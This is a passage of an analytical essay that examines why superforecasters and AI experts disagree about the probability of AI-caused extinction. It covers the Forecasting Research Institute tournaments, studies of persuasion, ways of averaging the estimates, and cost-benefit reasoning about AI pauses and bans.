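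The same reasoning should apply to strong skeptics. Only a disaster before 2100 would count against a forecast of one in a million, and each uneventful year will feel like confirmation to the person who made it. Skeptics' forecasts look less extreme only because researchers usually measure the gap in percentage points. As a ratio, one in a million is 3,800 times lower than the superforecasters' median, while a forecast of 37% is only about 97 times higher. Both forecasts were within the middle 90% of those made in the tournament.

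FRI could use its existing data to check whether the people with the lowest long-range forecasts also made ordinary short-range forecasts and underestimated how worried others were. If they did, confirmation-seeking would look like a problem on both sides. If only the worried participants showed the pattern, the skeptics would have a better case that bias is mostly among the worried.

Research on politics gives some reason to expect that it isn't. Psychologists have long argued over whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* found only very small and not fully consistent links between people's ideology and how they revised their beliefs.

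 The 2026 study wasn't about AI, but it is a warning against assuming that only one side of a dispute resists evidence.

The 2023 collaboration also counts against the strongest version of the idea, that people look only for confirmation and find reasons to dismiss contrary news. Three concerned participants lowered their forecasts because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously.

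Two recent studies tested whether arguments about AI risk change people's minds. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could cause extinction, followed by a conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and then audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after:

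| How much they had already heard about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | No change | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The people who knew the arguments best changed their views least. Confirmation-seeking predicts this if they had already committed to a view, but so does Bayes' rule, because an argument someone has already heard is not new evidence. The study had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend. Soares and Kestin also ran the survey themselves, so some people may have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted.

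Field randomly assigned each expert to read either one of three short texts about the dangers of technology or, for comparison, a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. The experts became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Field suspects that many experts are skeptical because they don't know the research. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. People may also read more about safety because they are already worried. Before the Harvard event, people who knew more about the arguments were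 no more worried than the others. FRI's skeptics stayed skeptical after weeks of reading, so unfamiliarity can't explain their low forecasts.

### Peers, careers and reputations

In the collaboration, each group's best crux was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this reflects trust in peers' judgment (informational influence) more than a wish to fit in (normative influence), but they couldn't separate the two in their study.

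Pressure to fit in during the XPT can't have created the gap between the groups' forecasts, because the gap was widest when participants were still forecasting alone. It may have helped keep the forecasts apart later, though, because teammates' votes decided the persuasion prizes, and the arguments that please teammates may not be the ones most likely to persuade an opponent.

An expert's career could influence their view of the risk in either direction. AI safety researchers may find it easier to get funding if others think the danger is serious, while companies that build AI have reasons to prefer that people think it is not. Field asked experts how far they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

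These answers fit the idea that people believe what suits their careers, but the answers would be the same if worried people chose to work on safety. Field's sample also had only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship program that Field took part in. And industry respondents were the least likely to agree that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, contrary to what self-interest would predict.

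Following people as they enter and leave AI safety work would help show whether the work raises their forecasts. If their forecasts were already high before they took the job, the job didn't cause that. If the forecasts rose afterward, the cause could be new colleagues, new incentives or new knowledge, and researchers would need to compare these people with others who studied the same material without changing jobs.

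Concern for their reputations may also push superforecasters toward low estimates. A forecaster who gives extinction a 10% chance may look gullible today. One who gives it 0.1% will never have to admit a mistake, because nobody would survive to see the forecast fail. Nobody has measured how much this affects forecasts. Samotsvety's forecasters published much higher estimates than most superforecasters, so the pressure doesn't keep every forecaster from giving a high one.

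Differences in personality might also explain the disagreement. The skeptics in the collaboration spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered email more readily, which made FRI wonder whether they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience. FRI gave no personality tests. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, who may have earned that title partly by being diligent, so their greater diligence may have nothing to do with their views on AI.

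### Habits from ordinary questions

Most things that forecasters predict don't change much before the deadline, so staying near the status quo is usually a good habit, but it may be a bad one for AI. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* makes this complaint about machine-learning researchers. According to the post, most of them assume that things go well by default, though they aren't confident that advanced AI will, and they see no need to act until the evidence against this assumption is overwhelming.

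If superforecasters have a similar habit, they should underestimate large changes of every kind, good as well as bad. Some evidence suggests that they do. They underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than the experts did. In the collaboration, the skeptics also gave a very happy world with powerful AI only about a third of the probability that the concerned group gave it. If they underestimated only danger, that would not explain their doubt about the good outcome.

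But the habit of expecting slow technical progress didn't stop the skeptics from expecting powerful AI this century, and by spring 2026, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did. If this habit was the main reason superforecasters gave low forecasts of extinction in 2022, those forecasts should have risen by now. FRI could test this by asking the same superforecasters the 2022 question again. If they still say 0.38%, the habit was probably not the main reason for their answer.

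The concerned group may also have unhelpful habits. Blake thought its members found catastrophes much easier to imagine than harmless futures, and so gave catastrophes too much probability. One expert in Field's survey complained that a reading just extended a line on a graph, and joked that anyone who could predict the future this way would be rich from the stock market. Extending trend lines has worked well for AI benchmarks, but it is less useful for extinction, which has no trend line.

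People may also use small percentages loosely, because the difference between 1% and 0.01% rarely matters on everyday questions. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When an interviewer asked her about the chance that AI would cause human extinction, she wanted to be optimistic and suggested about 15%. When FRI surveyed the public with a list of reference probabilities, several people chose the lowest one. When FRI removed the lowest ones, several chose the new lowest. They may have meant only "very unlikely". Superforecasters have more practice with numbers, so this habit is more likely to have raised the experts' forecasts than the superforecasters'.

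### Telling the explanations apart

The evidence best supports the explanation that the two groups had both different starting points and different standards of evidence. This fits what participants wrote and explains why they could understand each other and still disagree. Habits from forecasting ordinary questions probably contributed to the superforecasters' mistakes about the speed of AI progress, but it is less clear that those habits caused their low extinction forecasts. It is plausible that both groups looked for evidence that confirmed their views, but the evidence for this so far is weak and comes from only one group. Nobody has properly tested the effects of careers and reputations.

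Existing studies can't separate some of these causes. A superforecaster who has watched hundreds of questions end in no change will reasonably start by assuming that little will change, so a habit of expecting little change can look identical to a reasoned starting assumption. The collaboration also can't separate people's training from their views on AI, because its concerned group included no superforecasters.

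A better experiment would include worried superforecasters and unworried AI experts. It could use simulated worlds in which researchers know how often disasters happen but participants don't. The researchers would ask for an initial forecast, then randomly vary what participants see and who sees their answers. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Possible cause of the gap | What the researchers would vary | Result that would support it |
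|---|---|---|
| Different starting points | The strength of the evidence | The groups begin far apart but give the evidence the same Bayes factor |
| Distrust of theory | A theoretical argument or an equally informative demonstration | Skeptics respond less to the argument but not to the demonstration |
| Confirmation-seeking | Whether participants will learn the outcome that week or never | People give more weight to evidence for their own view when they will never learn the outcome |
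| Peers and reputation | Whether forecasts are private or visible to peers | The gap is wider when peers can see the forecasts |
| Status-quo habits | Whether the simulated world changes slowly or quickly | Superforecasters still expect too little change after seeing that their world changes quickly |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* found that its experts also disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and it recommends adversarial collaboration to resolve disagreements that repeated surveys could not. A collaboration that included experiments like these would be more likely than FRI's to explain the disagreement.

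## What each side takes the gap to show

Nobody has run the experiments that could distinguish between these explanations, but many people have already decided what the gap means. Some think it shows that AI experts worry too much, while others think it shows that superforecasters worry too little. Readers who can't choose between the groups can either combine their estimates or conclude that such numbers are too unreliable to use.

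### Experts who were worried to begin with

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor say they think the AI experts' estimates are probably inflated. They argue that people often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues reinforce this belief. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear that it will do enormous harm. They also say that a high "p(doom)" (probability of doom) has become a way for AI safety researchers to show commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust any forecast of extinction from AI, but if people must use one, they prefer the superforecasters'.

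The later surveys partly support them, since roughly half of the 2022 gap on catastrophe probably came from which experts FRI recruited. But this selection doesn't show that the experts are wrong. If AI were likely to kill everyone, people who noticed this would work on preventing it, so the field would be full of worried specialists either way. The selection is a reason to give the experts' number less weight, but not a reason to adopt the superforecasters' 0.38%.

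Selection also doesn't explain some of the best-known converts well. McCluskey considered the tournament weaker evidence than later changes of opinion among leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Both had helped to develop modern AI long before they became known for warning about it. A skeptic can reply that two famous converts are a hand-picked sample, because researchers who stayed calm didn't make the news.

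Narayanan and Kapoor give two other reasons for their view. First, earlier research found trained forecasters more accurate than domain experts. That reason is weaker now, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Second, the log score penalizes a wrong forecast of zero without limit, which could push unsure forecasters toward the high end of their range. This effect can't explain much of the gap, because the XPT paid nobody for the accuracy of their own forecasts for 2100.

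### Generalists facing something new

McCluskey suspects that many of the other superforecasters misjudged AI. Someone who follows AI through the headlines has seen 75 years of hype, with a major breakthrough always predicted to be about 30 years away. Industries rarely switch from overstating their progress for decades to understating it, but McCluskey thinks the AI industry had done so by 2022. McCluskey guesses that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become.

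Some readers of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, went further. One compared forecasting the effects of superintelligence to forecasting what happens after aliens land in a Vermont meadow, which includes guessing whether the aliens are friendly. Another thought the best physicists of 1935 would have seen almost no chance that anyone would build and use an atomic bomb within ten years.

The problem with this argument is that a new technology can be harmless as well as dangerous. People remember the atomic bomb because it worked, and forget equally novel ideas that failed. Also, not all the superforecasters were ignorant of AI. One who commented on the blog had a PhD in machine learning and gave detailed reasons for doubt, including that rival AIs might not cooperate and that an AI would need machines to run the power plants before it killed everyone. Another participant complained that most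 of the worried people knew machine learning only superficially.

Misjudging the technology can't be the whole explanation either, because the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration expected powerful AI this century and still gave low estimates. McCluskey counts the superforecasters' growing skepticism during the tournament as evidence for their view, but is unsure how much weight to give it, since many of the changes may have been "the blind leading the blind".

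### Combining the estimates

The tournament's organizers hoped to avoid this choice. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), a reading of Alexander's post, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce forecasts that both groups could accept. That failed, so readers who trust both groups have to combine their forecasts themselves.

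In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives about equal weight to alignment specialists, who are mostly more pessimistic than he is, and to ordinary AI experts and common sense, which would lower his estimate of the risk. These influences cancel out, so he keeps his own estimate of a 20% chance of doom. He admits that he may be attached to this number partly because it sounds neither too high nor too low.

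Readers without a view of their own need a rule, and two common rules give very different answers. The collaboration's final medians were 0.12% for the skeptics and 20% for the concerned group. Their simple average is

(0.12% + 20%) ÷ 2 ≈ 10%

The other rule is the geometric mean of the odds. It turns each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the square root and turns the result back into a probability:

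√(0.0012/0.9988 × 0.20/0.80) ≈ 0.0173, or about 1.7%

The simple average is the right rule for someone who thinks one group's number is correct but can't tell which. For that person, there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20%, which alone adds 10 percentage points to the average. The skeptics' exact number hardly matters. If they had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the average would still be about 10%.

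The geometric mean suits someone who thinks both groups are trying to measure the same thing and that each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Another advantage is that if new evidence triples each group's odds, the combined odds triple too. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to low forecasts. If the skeptics had said one in a million, the result would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. A single forecast of zero makes the result zero, and seven XPT participants forecast zero.

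The gap between the rules remains large if a reader trusts one group more than the other:

| Weight on the concerned group | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 12.8% |

The choice of averaging method affects the combined estimate more than most of the findings about the two groups do. Someone who gives the concerned group only 10% of the weight and uses a simple average gets a higher estimate than someone who weights both groups equally and uses the geometric mean. By comparison, the best shared crux for 2030 should narrow the gap between the groups by about one percentage point. The AI benchmark results could raise a reader's confidence in the concerned group from 50% to 79%, by the cautious calculation, raising the simple average from 10% to 16%.

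The choice of averaging rule matters a lot here because the estimates are far apart. The simple average of the XPT's medians, 0.38% and 3%, is 1.7%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.1%. When FRI combined Blake's and Yael's forecasts of a dangerous finding by an evaluator, using a simple average instead would have changed the result by only about one percentage point.

*Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay about uncertainty in AI forecasts, defends the geometric mean of odds as a default but accepts that there is a reasonable case for the simple average. The simple average seems to fit the collaboration better, because the groups disagreed about what kind of event the arrival of powerful AI would be, and a reader who can't tell which group is right has to take both possibilities seriously. But giving the concerned group's 20% a weight of 50% is then a strong claim, because it means thinking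 there is an even chance that the 20% is correct.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to combining the estimates at all, because combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. Narayanan and Kapoor add that averaging doesn't help if most forecasters share the same bias. Decision-makers can reply that they have to weigh the two groups somehow, and that writing down the weights at least lets others see and challenge them. This is a good reason to combine the estimates openly, but it doesn't make the combined estimate accurate.

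### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that a government that limits what people can do should be able to explain why, in terms that reasonable people could accept. If it restricts AI because of a 10% risk of extinction, it needs to explain where the 10% came from.

Such an explanation could rest on similar events in the past, on a reliable theory, or on the forecaster's track record. Scientists have the first two for asteroids. They can estimate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use physics to work out roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no comparable history or theory. The XPT's forecasts also varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it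 at 12% or more.

They also doubt that a track record can help. They compare two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better log score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

Those figures overstate the difficulty, because they are based on two people forecasting different events. If both answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1%. But the XPT has only 38 scored questions so far, so the practical conclusion still holds.

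Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, adds that even an accurate number may not help anyone decide what to do. He describes a mainframe computer maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously asked what kind of machine would supply it. Even with perfect forecasts, the company could have missed the arrival of laptops and game consoles. Harford thinks people need to discuss how to regulate AI and prevent disasters, and he questions whether trading p(doom) figures is a good way to begin.

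According to Harford, one advantage of the dashboard of AI-made forecasts that FRI launched in 2026 is that it also covers smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths. People can observe such disasters, which might reveal something about the larger risks. But the blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people fear.

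Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express a degree of belief about a one-time event. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give such probabilities. They argue that the estimates of AI extinction risk are too poorly supported to justify restricting anyone.

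A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay found a more serious problem. The two say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgment about how large the risk is and what would change it. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the risk is high.

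Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty. A government that decides not to restrict AI because it distrusts the forecasts is still assuming that the risk is low enough to accept.

### When the gap changes a decision

Some skeptics in the collaboration thought the risk justified action even by their own low estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one who saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both risks were far too high. Whether that is right depends on what people would have to give up to respond.

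Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and a government values each life at $1 million. The loss is then $8,000 trillion. A measure is worth its cost if

risk × share of the risk it removes × loss > cost

Here are three imaginary measures, with invented costs and effects:

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research and testing | $100 billion | 10% | 0.0125% |
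| A long pause in AI development | $20 trillion | 50% | 0.5% |
| A ban on advanced AI until 2100 | $400 trillion | 100% | 5% |

The skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% both justify the research, so the two groups could support it without settling their disagreement. Only the concerned group's estimate justifies the pause or the ban. The method of combining the estimates can also matter, because the pause is worth it at a combined estimate of either 1.7% or 10%, but the ban only at 10%.

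For the skeptic's example, the loss is 60% as large, so the thresholds rise to about 0.02%, 0.8% and 8%. Either a 1% or a 25% risk would justify the research and the pause, but only the 25% risk would justify the ban. The skeptic is therefore right about the first two measures and wrong about the third. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100. On these assumptions, that risk is high enough to justify the pause, but the median skeptic's 0.12% risk of existential catastrophe isn't.

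Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a 1% risk of billions of deaths would justify drastic measures, perhaps even stopping AI development, so they think it is very important to ask whether the 1% has any basis. They also warn against counting all the people who might ever live. If the loss is a hundred times larger, the probability needed to justify the pause drops to 0.005%, and even the skeptics' estimate is high enough. If the loss is large enough, any probability above zero justifies almost any sacrifice. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

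The gap can also determine whether a measure makes humanity safer at all, because a measure can create risks of its own. Alexander guesses that during a 30-year pause there would be a 5% chance of humanity destroying itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline. Together these nearly equal his 20% for AI. He still favors a pause, partly because a shorter one would carry less risk. But someone who puts the AI risk at 0.12% and thinks AI would have prevented those other disasters should oppose a 30-year pause even if it had no other drawbacks.

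Low forecasts may also depend on people taking precautions. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid that humanity is certain to deflect. The forecast risk of extinction is then about zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection mission for that reason. Several skeptics expected society to respond to dangerous AI. If a government used their forecasts as a reason not to respond, it would remove part of the basis for those forecasts. Before using either group's number, a policymaker would need to know what the risk would be without the proposed measure.

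Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger for Rodriguez and Harris, was struck that both groups saw a substantial chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. She took this to mean that both had reason to support many of the same precautions, even if the skeptics saw less urgency. Her argument is most convincing for work that takes a long time and stays useful, such as research on how to control AI. It is weaker for an expensive pause now, because the skeptics could wait and see how the technology develops.

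### How people have used the figures

In public debate, people often quote the personal estimates of prominent figures. Shendruk lists 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 10% to 30% for Elon Musk. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, drew wide attention in September 2026 when he wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was above 10%. Shendruk objects that no data support such numbers, so their authority comes from the speaker's reputation. A 2023 statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, gave no probability. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the statement but prefer its bluntness to what they see as false precision.

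People also disagree about which estimates count as optimistic. Lina Khan gave 15% as an optimist's estimate, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that is about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic. By their standard, an optimist's estimate would be around 0.015%, which is lower than even the median skeptic's estimate in FRI's study.

Karger says that people at US congressional hearings on AI have tended to assume the risk is large enough to matter without saying how large. He wants FRI's forecasts to give these debates a starting point, so that people can say whether they are more or less worried than a known group and explain why. His example is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has tracked economists' expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s.

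Officials may be slow to use forecasts like these, even for ordinary events. Karger cites research by Michael Horowitz and colleagues, who found that US intelligence agencies didn't build crowd forecasts into their internal reports, although the forecasts had proved accurate. Analysts had little reason to take part, since a bad forecast could embarrass them and a good one might be forgotten. Decision-makers also wanted explanations and weren't ready to act on a number alone.
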